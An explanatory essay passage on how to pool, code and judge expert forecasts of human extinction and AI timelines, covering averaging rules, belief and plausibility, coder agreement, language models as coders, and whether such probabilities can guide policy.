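Pooling forecasts is nearly always more accurate than relying on one forecaster, as the Forecasting Research Institute found on the 2022 tournament's resolved questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) tested this for AI systems by collecting ten forecasts from a model on each of 1,610 questions. The error score was 0.1182 for a single forecast, 0.1140 for the mean of ten and 0.1138 for the median. The mean and median scored almost the same, probably because ten runs of one system rarely produce outliers extreme enough to pull the mean away from the median.

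People produce more outliers. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compared the mean and the median on groups of thirty human forecasts from a forecasting tournament, and the median generally did better. The geometric mean of odds has done better still in two larger tests. In one of them, a 2014 study, Satopää and others pooled the answers of 1,300 forecasters to 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean beat both the mean and the median, and an extremised version, which moves the pooled probability closer to 0 or 1, did best.

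The other test used 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. These are the Brier scores, with lower scores better:

| Rule | Recent forecasts count for more | All forecasts count equally |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.122 | 0.138 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.134 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.130 |
| Geometric mean, extremised away from 50% | 0.111 | 0.126 |
| Geometric mean, extremised away from 36% | 0.106 | 0.120 |

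The last row uses 36%, the share of the questions that turned out "yes", as the starting point. Forecasters could not have known that share in advance, so the score somewhat overstates how well the rule would have done. The result still supports the argument that extremising should start from the base rate. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved every rule by 0.013 to 0.016, about twice the gap between the mean and the geometric mean.

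Too much extremising can also make forecasts worse. On a slightly smaller set of Metaculus questions, a power of 2.5 did worse than no extremising on the logarithmic score, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Metaculus forecasters were underconfident in the site's early years and less so later, which reduced the benefit of extremising. A power that suits one group in one period may not suit another.

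These results carry over poorly to extinction. When all the individual forecasts lie between 10% and 90%, the mean and the geometric mean of odds usually differ by less than three percentage points, so the tests mostly compare the rules where they nearly agree. Extinction forecasts run from zero to near certainty, and over that range the rules differ by factors of ten or more. The Brier score also barely distinguishes between small probabilities. When an event does not happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.000001, and a few questions with forecasts near 50% will outweigh that difference.

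The gains from weighting are also unavailable, because a one-off survey has no recent forecasts to favour and performance weights like Cooke's need test questions that resemble extinction. Growiec and Prettner report that Metaculus forecasters' mean probability of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5% in March 2026, with AI contributing about three percentage points. The site's record on elections and technology is some reason to take its forecasters seriously, but it does not show that a mean is the right way to pool their forecasts on this question.

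A fairer test would use thousands of unrelated events that forecasters think very unlikely, such as a particular small bank failing next month. The analyst could then check whether events with a pooled probability of 0.1% happen about once in a thousand times, and which pooling rule best matches the observed frequencies. But the result would show how people estimate the chances of rare events with known frequencies, and human extinction has no known frequency.

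### When two camps need two figures

Sometimes experts fall into groups that disagree about how the world works, and a pooled figure matches nobody's view. In the adversarial collaboration on AI, the sceptics finished at a median of 0.12% and the concerned group at 20%. The mean of those two figures is 10.1%, while pooling them by the geometric mean of odds gives 1.7%. The groups did not arrive at either pooled figure through discussion.

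The median of the combined group would be worse, because it would depend on whom the organisers invited. With 11 people in each camp, it would fall in the gap between them, and one more participant on either side would move it into that person's camp. Any figure that pools the experts and superforecasters from the 2022 tournament has the same problem to a lesser degree. The Forecasting Research Institute reported those groups separately.

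Growiec and Prettner describe a similar split among AI experts: some see AI as a tool that people can control, others as an agent that they cannot. If only one of these views can be right, the situation roughly meets the condition under which Tammet and colleagues find the mean correct. But the weights should then be the probabilities that each view is right, not the number of people who hold it. An analyst who weights the two camps in the adversarial collaboration equally gets 10.1%, and one who gives the sceptics 90% of the weight gets 2.1%. Publishing both camps' figures, 0.12% and 20%, lets readers apply their own weights.

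Keith's (1996) journal editorial, *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, raised the same problem in climate research. *Hierarchical Fusion of Expert Opinion in the TBM* (Ha-Duong 2008) proposed a procedure and tried it on 16 experts' opinions about how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles. Ha-Duong grouped the experts into schools of thought. Within each school, he used a cautious rule that avoids counting shared evidence twice. Across schools, he assumed only that at least one is right, so the result includes everything that any school considers possible. This produces a wider range than treating all 16 experts as equals, but an analyst must assign each expert to a school, even those who fit neither of two camps.

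### Belief and plausibility

A range can also express how much an individual expert does not know. In a 2013 review of methods for estimating the risk of human extinction, Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel considered *imprecise probabilities*, which give a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number. An expert who knows little might say "between 0.1% and 20%", and one who knows more might say "between 2% and 4%". Tonn and Stiefel recommended combining several methods because none met all their criteria.

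Lohn (2026) proposes a related pair of numbers in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. *Belief* measures the strength of the evidence for a claim, and *plausibility* is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. In Lohn's example, someone has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, because one side is known to have a star. The plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen sides might have stars too. A person asked for a probability might say 1/3, the share of stars among the sides they have seen.

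Lohn splits each expert's view into three parts that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and plausibility is C + I. He calculates probability as C / (C + N), which leaves out ignorance, so views with very different levels of ignorance can produce the same probability. For example, the probability is 25% when C is 0.25, N is 0.75 and I is 0, and also when C is 0.001, N is 0.003 and I is 0.996. The plausibility is 0.25 in the first case and 0.997 in the second.

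On this scheme, people whose probabilities differ by a factor of 250 could agree entirely about the evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it. Lohn shows this with figures from the adversarial collaboration, where the sceptics gave 0.1% and the concerned group gave 25%. Both groups could have a belief of 0.0005 that a catastrophe will occur if the sceptics had a belief of 0.4995 that it won't and the concerned group had a belief of only 0.0015 that it won't. This is only a mathematical possibility. Nobody asked the participants for these numbers, and Lohn expects the two groups to differ on the evidence for catastrophe as well.

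The scheme gives several ways to combine expert statements. In Lohn's example, one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. The first choice is how to treat the remaining 85% and 80%.

If the analyst counts the remainder as ignorance, neither expert offers evidence against catastrophe, so its plausibility is 1. The combined ignorance is 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, and the combined belief is 1 − 0.68 = 0.32.

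If the analyst counts the remainder as certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the experts agree on catastrophe with weight 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with weight 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The other 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, which gives a belief of 0.03 / 0.71 = 0.042 and the same plausibility. Yager's rule assigns the conflict to ignorance, which gives a belief of 0.03 and a plausibility of 0.03 + 0.29 = 0.32.

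Lohn also discounts the experts by treating each as only 30% reliable, so that 70% of each view becomes ignorance:

| Treatment of the 15% and 20% | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Remainder is ignorance | 0.32 | 1 |
| Remainder is certainty against, Dempster's rule | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Remainder is certainty against, Yager's rule | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Experts 30% reliable, Dempster's rule | 0.078 | 0.58 |
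| Experts 30% reliable, Yager's rule | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| Experts 30% reliable and using the same evidence | 0.052 | 0.75 |

The last row uses *logarithmic pooling*, which is related to the geometric mean of odds. Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling when experts have read the same articles and reached different conclusions. Dempster's and Yager's rules instead assume that each expert brings independent evidence. For comparison, the mean and the geometric mean of odds for 15% and 20% are both about 17%.

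Dempster's rule assumes that the experts' evidence is independent, which gives odd results for a large panel. Suppose 100 experts each assign a 1% belief to catastrophe. If the analyst treats the other 99% as ignorance, the combined belief in catastrophe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the analyst treats it as belief that catastrophe won't happen, the combined figure is practically zero. Neither calculation suits experts on extinction, because they share much of their evidence.

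The figure of 0.042 also assumes a starting point. A Bayesian would get it by multiplying the two experts' odds, which is correct only if both experts began at 50%. If they had begun at 1% and independent evidence had raised them to 15% and 20%, the combined probability would be 81%. So Dempster's rule has the same base-rate problem as extremising.

Dempster's rule can also give strange results when experts strongly disagree. Suppose one expert is 99% certain that humanity will flourish and 1% certain that it will stagnate, while another is 99% certain of extinction and 1% certain of stagnation. Stagnation is the only outcome to which both give any weight, so the rule discards the conflict and makes stagnation 100% certain. Lotfi Zadeh criticized the rule with examples like this in the 1980s. Lohn accepts that some combinations lead to paradoxes, and that having several techniques with widely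 varying results is an important shortcoming.

He also concedes that belief and plausibility are as hard to elicit as probability, since both put numbers on things nobody knows. Experts have had more practice with probabilities. But people may find it easier to judge how reliable an expert is than whether the expert's claim is true, as juries do with witnesses. There is no record of outcomes that could settle which approach is more accurate, and Lohn argues that the main purpose is to communicate risk better. He proposes that policymakers keep asking for a probability and also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the catastrophe.

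Those two questions are worth asking even if nobody combines the answers. Plausibility is easier to misuse. Lohn suggests that high ignorance about AI could produce alarmingly large plausibility figures, which could prompt stronger policy. But a claim nobody has investigated has a plausibility near 1 whatever its merits, and so does the claim that AI will prevent some other catastrophe. A policymaker shown a plausibility of 0.997 without the belief of 0.001 would have good reason to feel misled.

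## How far the result depends on the analyst's choices

Pooling five forecasts of extinction gave 12.7% or 2.7%, depending on which average the analyst used. An analyst who starts from written statements also decides what number to assign to each statement and whose statements to include. Readers can check how much these decisions matter only if the analyst publishes the statements alongside the numbers, which few do. The best documented case concerns predictions of when AI will match human abilities. These are dates, not estimates of risk, but the analyst had to interpret the same kinds of vague phrases, bounds and ranges.

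### Ninety-five predictions as single years

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 statements about AI that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had gathered for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then called the Singularity Institute. The statements went back to the 1950s, and 95 of them indicated when human-level AI would arrive. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to one year by these rules:

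1. If the author gave a range, take the midpoint, rounded down.
2. If the author gave a year with a 50% probability, take that year.
3. If the source reported many experts' opinions, take the median expert's year.
4. If the author predicted a weaker or stronger kind of AI and gave no other date, take that date unchanged.

Some phrases could mean either a range or an end date, and Armstrong had to judge each from its context. If someone wrote in 2000 that AI would arrive "within thirty years", the midpoint rule gives 2015, while reading the phrase as an end date gives 2030.

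Armstrong and Sotala compared 62 predictions by experts with 33 by non-experts. Of the expert predictions, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 (39%) of the non-expert predictions. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, and that expertise seemed to add nothing.

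The midpoint rule may have helped create the cluster at 16 to 25 years. A coder who treats "within forty years" as a range records it as a 20-year forecast. Counting such statements would show how much the rule contributed.

Armstrong wanted others to test his readings, so in *AI timeline prediction data* he published one version of the database with his dates and one without, and asked readers to choose their own rules before coding the predictions. AI Impacts later did so. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes how the group first removed duplicates, survey summaries and repeated predictions by the same person, and added a few missing predictions, which left 65. For each one, the group then asked from what year the statement implies that AI is more likely than not, and until what year it implies that AI is less likely than not.

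| Data and reading | Median year | Mean year |
|---|---|---|
| Original data, Armstrong's dates | 2030 | 2040 |
| Cleaned data, Armstrong's dates | 2030 | 2046 |
| Cleaned data, AI more likely than not from | 2037 | 2067 |
| Cleaned data, AI less likely than not until | 2033 | 2067 |

Removing about a third of the predictions did not change the median, but changing the rule for converting statements into dates moved the median by three to seven years and the mean by 21. Neither rule is clearly better. Under Armstrong's rule, "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" can end up 50 years apart, although the speakers probably meant much the same thing. Under the other rule, someone who says that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 is recorded as predicting 3000.

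The choice of material also mattered. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people. In about half of the comparisons, the survey's median date was later, typically by around a decade. This would be expected if people with surprising views are more eager to publish them.

### The misread column

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that Armstrong and Sotala's public spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert. It did have a column for how each author had reached the prediction, and "expert authority" was one of eight possible entries. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace 2016) points out that 62 predictions had that entry and 33 did not, exactly the numbers of "experts" and "non-experts" in Armstrong and Sotala's paper. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

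The entry seems to have covered experts who offered only their intuition and non-experts who relied on experts. An AI researcher who argued from a model was therefore counted as a non-expert. Five people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, appeared in both groups. The paper actually compared predictions based on unexplained expert opinion with all the others.

Armstrong then redid the comparison with four groups. The share who put AI 10 to 25 years away was 54% for researchers working on artificial general intelligence, 27% for other AI researchers, 47% for futurists and 13% for everyone else. The shares differ, but the groups are tiny, and 13% could be one prediction out of eight. The correction therefore removes the evidence that experts and non-experts predict alike, but it doesn't show that experts predict better.

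The new analysis still shows some of the preference for dates about two decades away, since 36% of all its predictions fell between 10 and 25 years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still cites the pattern, with a warning about the small dataset. The mistake went unnoticed for four years, and Grace could find it only because Armstrong and Sotala had published their data. Fixing the list of experts before the analysis would have prevented the mistake.

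### Rerunning the survey of AI researchers

Survey answers are already numbers, so nobody has to interpret phrases, but the analyst's choices can still change the result. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 AI Impacts survey's answers about when machines would match human workers, but not its answers about extinction.

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The original analysts fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve, to each person's three points and averaged the curves. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable parameters, so it can't always pass through three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve had 99.98%, which multiplies the odds by 777. Adamczewski replaced the gamma distributions with curves that match every point exactly. Some individual curves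 changed a great deal, but the combined forecast changed little because most of the original fits were acceptable.

The pooling rule had a much larger effect. Respondents' mean probability that machines could do every occupation within 20 years was 12.3%, and the median was 2%. For 50 years, the mean was 24.7% and the median 10%. The mean is useless for pooling years instead of probabilities. The mean number of years until a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation was 784,000, against a median of 70, because a few people wrote enormous numbers. Adamczewski could not use the geometric mean of odds because many answers were exactly 0% or 100%. He chose the median, but rated his confidence that it improved on the mean as "very low".

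Question framing also made a large difference, since the published forecast for occupations came 69 years after the one for tasks. Adamczewski combined the two sets of answers with equal weight:

| Analysis | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, exact curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

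The occupations row comes from his own rerun, which gave 2110 instead of the original paper's 2116. His combined analysis moves the 20% date for tasks 17 years later and the 80% date seven years earlier, so it changes how certain the respondents seem as well as when they expect the event.

Reporting the two framings separately would avoid the arbitrary equal weights, but Adamczewski doubts that readers would use both. He looked at 20 articles that cited the survey and found that seven reported at least one of the two forecasts. Six of these gave only the earlier forecast, for tasks, and one gave both. The forecasts are also becoming outdated. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, within nine months, its panel raised its expectations of AI's impact.

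### Recoding the five forecasts

Suppose the five forecasts of 0.1%, 0.5%, 3%, 10% and 50% came from written statements, three of them vague. The first expert called extinction "negligible", which one coder enters as 0.1% and another as one in a million. The third gave "a single-digit percentage", which the first coder enters as 3%, the geometric mean of 1% and 9%, and the second as 5%, their midpoint. The fifth said extinction "could well happen", which they enter as 50% and 20% respectively.

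| Reading that changes | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7% | 3% | 2.7% |
| Last expert: 20% instead of 50% | 6.7% | 3% | 2.1% |
| First expert: one in a million instead of 0.1% | 12.7% | 3% | 0.7% |
| Third expert: 5% instead of 3% | 13.1% | 5% | 3.0% |

Because each average is sensitive to different experts, an analyst with limited time should choose the average first and then check the statements that can change it.

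The same thing happens with real estimates of risk. One copy of Aird's (2020) database has extra columns that convert eight estimates of total risk to a common period of a century. Their mean is 18.2% and their median 17.6%. One of the eight is Rees's remark about the odds of present civilisation surviving, which the copy treats as a 51% risk. If the analyst leaves it out because civilisation could end without an existential catastrophe, the mean falls to 13.5% but the median only to 17.0%.

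### Do two coders agree?

To find out how much the probabilities depend on who interprets the statements, the analyst can have two coders assign numbers to the same statements without seeing each other's answers. Where possible, the coders should also not know who wrote each statement, because they may read "possible" as a higher probability if it comes from someone known for worrying about existential catastrophe.

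The analyst then needs a measure of agreement. A correlation won't do, since a coder who always entered twice the other's odds would correlate perfectly on the scale of log-odds. *Krippendorff's alpha* avoids this problem:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. When the entries are numbers, the analyst can measure the observed disagreement as the average squared difference between the two coders' entries for the same statement, and the disagreement expected by chance as the average squared difference between all pairs of entries, regardless of statement or coder.

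The scale matters a great deal. Take two coders who differ on only one of the five experts:

| Where they differ | Alpha on probabilities | Alpha on log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| First expert: 0.1% against one in a million | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Last expert: 50% against 20% | 0.63 | 0.96 |

If two analysts' estimates for the least worried expert differ by a factor of a thousand, the difference barely shows on the probability scale. Risk estimates often differ by factors that large, so log-odds are the better default for measuring agreement. An analyst who plans to report a mean should report agreement on both scales, because disagreements near 50% affect the mean most. Log-odds are undefined for a probability of zero, so the analyst has to measure agreement on zeros separately.

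A written codebook with definitions and examples of hard cases can greatly raise agreement. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) labelled the same 100 texts twice for whether each discussed an adversary's domestic politics. Agreement (alpha) was about 0.27 with brief instructions and 0.64 after they added clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Some disagreement may remain whatever the instructions. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), three coders of educational conversations trained together for three rounds, and the overlap between their labels was still only 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1.

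The analyst should calculate agreement before the coders discuss their differences. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), agreement among human coders (alpha) rose from 0.46 to 0.79 after one person had ruled on the disputed cases, so the higher figure mainly measures how consistent that person was.

A coder can also check an interpretation by asking the authors what they meant, though people change their minds. The dataset includes Armstrong's own 2007 prediction of AI in 2207, which he no longer stood by when he published the data. Christiano said that anyone who asked him again for the figures he gave in 2019, including his 10%, would get "all different numbers". So the coder should ask what the author meant at the time and what the author thinks now, and record the answers separately.

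No published estimate of existential risk appears to report how well its coders agreed. Aird coded his database alone, although he invited corrections and marked doubtful entries. For one entry, he multiplied a 2–20% chance of a nuclear war by a 30% loss of humanity's potential to get 0.6–6%. He noted that he might have misread the source, which gave a horizon of 200 years when he suspected it should be 100. Armstrong and Sotala's dates also came from one reader. Beard and colleagues' review of published estimates gives no agreement statistic in its main text.

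### Language models as coders

A language model can serve as an inexpensive second coder, and recent tests show that models can apply a codebook about as consistently as careful people. Nakamura and colleagues gave 13 models yes-or-no labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, and labelled 100 texts per study themselves. In the seven studies where people agreed most, the average alpha was 0.61 between humans and 0.47 to 0.64 between humans and models, excluding one old, weak model. In the other seven, it was 0.28 between humans and 0.29 to 0.44 between humans and models. The models also had more trouble with texts that people disagreed about. In the first group of studies, they matched a human coder on 89% of the texts where two other humans agreed, and on 66% of those where the two disagreed.

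The human benchmark was fairly low, because the three researchers had no training or trial round before they started. The results show that models can stand in for graduate students given the same written instructions, but not that they can match a trained team.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) reached a more worrying conclusion in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from published studies, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos lean further right on economics than another's. Counting human labels as correct, even the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. By picking a model and trying a few wordings of the prompt, a researcher could produce a statistically significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no effect existed.

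If human coders disagree as often as Nakamura and colleagues found, some of those "wrong" conclusions may come from texts that have no single correct label. But ambiguity is unlikely to explain them all, because Baumann and colleagues found no correlation between human agreement on a task and the rate of wrong conclusions. Newer models may do better than the ones they tested, but their warning still applies to anyone who uses a model to compare, say, the risk estimates of academics and company staff. They recommend choosing the model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tried.

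*Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026), a study of how models answer financial questions, offers a closer match to the task of reading a stated risk from a text. An AI coder classified every answer, and a human who could not see its codes recoded 50 of them. The two agreed fully on 43. In another part of the study, two models picked out the main figure in each answer. A model then checked 100 answers on which they agreed and found no misread figures. However, those texts contained explicit numbers, and nobody in these studies asked a model to turn a vague warning about extinction into a probability.

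When two models turn an expert's words into a probability, they may agree because they share an opinion and read it into the words. In Julian Kauk's *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, the standard deviation of the models' answers fell from 5.5 percentage points for models released before 5 March 2026 to 3.4 for those released later. Two new models could therefore both enter 10% for "a real danger" and produce a high alpha. An analyst can guard against this by having people code a random sample, and by including test statements from experts who have privately given a figure far from 10%.

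A model's answers also vary from run to run. In Kauk's data, 54% of the variation in single answers reflected stable differences between models and their settings, and the rest was noise. Averaging five runs raised that share to 85%. Averaging also makes sense when models are coding expert statements, although it reduces only the noise, not the differences between models and their settings.

### Every defensible combination

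An analyst can run the analysis under every set of choices that a reasonable person might make, instead of defending one. The three vague statements above have two readings each, which gives eight sets of numbers. Applying three pooling rules to each set gives 24 results, ranging from 0.5% to 13.1%.

A large dataset would have far too many combinations to run. With two readings for each of 95 statements there are 2⁹⁵. For a single pooled figure the analyst needs only two, because the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds can only rise or stay level when one answer rises. The lowest reading of every statement gives the bottom of the range, and the highest reading gives the top:

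| Rule | All lowest readings | All highest readings |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.7% | 13.1% |
| Median | 3% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.5% | 3.0% |

Nakamura and colleagues propose much the same for yes-or-no labels. They would count every ambiguous text as a no, then as a yes, and report both results. To save work, they use disagreement between several models to find texts likely to be ambiguous, and have people check a random sample. When comparing two groups, such as experts and non-experts, the extremes of the difference come from using the highest readings for one group and the lowest for the other, and then the reverse.

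The analyst still decides which readings are defensible, so an analyst who wants a narrow range can leave some out. Listing the readings before seeing any results makes this harder, and publishing the code, as Adamczewski did, lets other people add readings they think are missing.

Comparing the combinations shows which choices a claim depends on. In the example, 20 of the 24 results are above 1%. The other four all come from using the geometric mean and reading "negligible" as one in a million, so someone who doubts that the risk exceeds 1% has to defend both choices. A figure above 10% requires using the arithmetic mean and reading "could well happen" as 50%. The range of results is not a confidence interval, and the share of combinations that support a claim is not the probability that the claim is true.

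## Whether the numbers are reliable enough to guide policy

In the example with five forecasts, the pooled chance of extinction ranged from 0.5% to 13.1%, although every reading and every pooling rule was defensible. A minister who used the top figure to justify a costly law would struggle to defend it to anyone who preferred the bottom one. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on such estimates at all in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology.

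### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Their reasoning has five steps:

1. A government that limits people's freedom must be able to justify its reasons to those who bear the cost.
2. A probability can be such a reason only if it rests on similar past cases, a sound theory, or a forecaster's proven skill.
3. No past cases resemble human extinction caused by AI.
4. No theory predicts how likely it is.
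5. Nobody can measure a forecaster's skill at predicting it.

They conclude that the estimates should not inform public policy, though they don't object to academics forecasting extinction or to private companies using the forecasts. They accept that a unique event can in principle have a probability, and that better evidence could change their minds. Their example of a policy that needs better support is a limit on releasing open AI models, which would require a sacrifice from people and companies who benefit from them.

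Narayanan and Kapoor have kept this position. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, treats AI as a technology like electricity or the internet. According to a summary by the Austin ML Journal Club (2025), it contrasts AI risk probabilities with the accident data behind insurance prices, and urges governments to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, the capacity to deal with harm. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) calls advanced AI transformative and expects its abilities to keep improving quickly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still favour a broad set of defences centred on resilience, a programme that doesn't depend on whether the chance of extinction is 0.1% or 10%.

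### Cases, theories and records

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, and Narayanan and Kapoor guess that choosing a different set of records might change the estimate by 20%. They reject the usual comparisons for AI, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, because none shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, disputes the claim that there are no comparable cases. Using several sets of such cases, he estimated starting probabilities of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for extinction caused by artificial general intelligence by 2070. He considers this a non-speculative reason for concern. But the top of the range is about 1,700 times the bottom, so the estimate depends largely on which cases the analyst chooses. His results weaken the claim that past cases are irrelevant,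 but they support the complaint that such cases cannot supply a usable number.

Narayanan and Kapoor say theory can support a probability estimate for only one threat to humanity, asteroid impact. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Researchers can then use physics and data from nuclear tests to work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Nothing similar exists for AI, whose dangers depend on future inventions and on how people govern them.

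Some researchers have tried to give these estimates more structure. *AI Survival Stories* (2026) classifies the ways humanity might survive AI and uses this classification to produce rough estimates of P(doom). Carlsmith's six premises also provide structure, but *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* recounts that reviewers who applied his framework arrived at different probabilities. Such frameworks show where people disagree, but the estimates still depend on someone's judgment of each part.

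Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a forecaster with a long record could have an undetected habit of exaggerating small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. F always reports it, while G rounds anything below 1% up to 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each forecaster must make about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

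These numbers are so large mainly because F and G forecast different events, so luck in which questions each one gets outweighs the difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under either score. If all the questions concerned events with probabilities below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. Exaggeration of small risks is therefore detectable in principle, though the 38 resolved questions from the 2022 tournament were far too few. The harder problem is that a good record on rare bank failures or storms would be weak evidence of skill at forecasting extinction. In the tournament, accuracy on near-term questions was almost unrelated to long-term views.

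They also suspect that scoring rules push estimates upwards, because the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for assigning 0% to something that happens. But this score doesn't reward exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million. The forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5%, which is also the probability the forecaster should act on.

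Narayanan and Kapoor's point about selection is stronger. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and stating a high P(doom) can signal commitment to the AI safety community. They leave aside biases in the other direction because, they argue, high estimates are being used to justify restrictions and so need closer scrutiny. That is reasonable in a debate about restrictions, but a list of upward biases alone cannot show that the estimates are too high.

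Critics add that if anyone's figures deserve weight, the superforecasters' do, because specialists have often done worse than trained forecasters. The tournament's resolved questions give this view little support, since superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate on them.

### Deciding without a number

In his main reply, Karger grants that the forecasts may be wrong but disputes the conclusion that they shouldn't guide policy. He told Rodriguez and Harris that anyone who makes a decision about a complex subject already relies on forecasts, their own or other people's. Refusing to publish a probability therefore doesn't remove it from the decision. When a legislature holds hearings on AI and extinction, its members assume that the risk is large enough to matter, but they rarely say how large they think it is.

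Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. A reader's comment under the essay asks how they can be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. Their claim compares the risk with restrictions to the risk without them, so they need evidence for it as much as their opponents need evidence for an estimate of 10%.

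Their best answer is that governments can choose policies that help across a wide range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Governments can adopt such policies without deciding whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%. The same reader replied that these policies should also be adequate if the risk is high. If they aren't, a government that does nothing more is betting that the risk is low.

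Another reply is that numbers can expose disagreements that vague words hide, as Kent found when he asked his colleagues what they meant by "serious possibility". Numbers can also show that people agree more than they thought. Ord says that his figures are meant to give only the right order of magnitude, and that someone who put the risk from AI at one in 100 instead of his one in ten should still treat it as a key global priority. Carlsmith gives each premise its own probability, so a critic can reject one and keep the rest. Critics who demand justification can challenge a stated number and its reasons more easily than a phrase like "a grave danger".

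Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people interpret numbers loosely too. Lina Khan, while chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for a figure about a thousand times lower, or 0.015%. In their view, experts turn vague fears into numbers that officials then interpret as vague fears, so leaving the numbers out would be more honest. Khan's remark supports their point about how officials may use probabilities. It also shows the benefit of stating one, because without the 15%, people would not have known what she meant by "techno-optimist".

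Karger's third point is that published forecasts give people something to compare their own views with. A critic can say they are much less worried than the experts in the tournament, and explain why. Karger compares this with economics, where surveys have tracked professional forecasts of inflation and growth since the 1960s. He argues that an unreliable estimate can have a place in public debate, but he doesn't claim that a government should adopt the median forecast.

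The comparison with inflation is imperfect because statisticians publish the actual rate every month, so forecasters can learn from their mistakes. Without such feedback, a reference set may mainly teach people what to say. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that later forecasters could start from the tournament's published medians, and their answers would then agree more without any new evidence. Karger himself says there is less evidence that this kind of forecast is useful than there is for weather forecasts, for example. He thinks policymakers will find it easier to rely on analysts who explain the mechanisms than on a "black box number".

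### When the argument itself is wrong

Even precise calculations can be unreliable, and for very small risks the error may be enormous. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth as its test case. Physicists had calculated that the danger was tiny, but such a calculation gives the probability of catastrophe only if the argument behind it is sound.

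If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and that in that case the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

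The result is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so making the calculation ten times more precise would barely change the result.

One in a thousand is an optimistic guess for the chance that an argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many serious errors never lead to a retraction. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. The flaw can be in an argument's background theory, in the model built on that theory, or in the arithmetic. If these are sound with probabilities of 99.9%, 99% and 99.9%, the chance of at least one failure is 1.2%, and the risk in the example rises to about one in 83,000.

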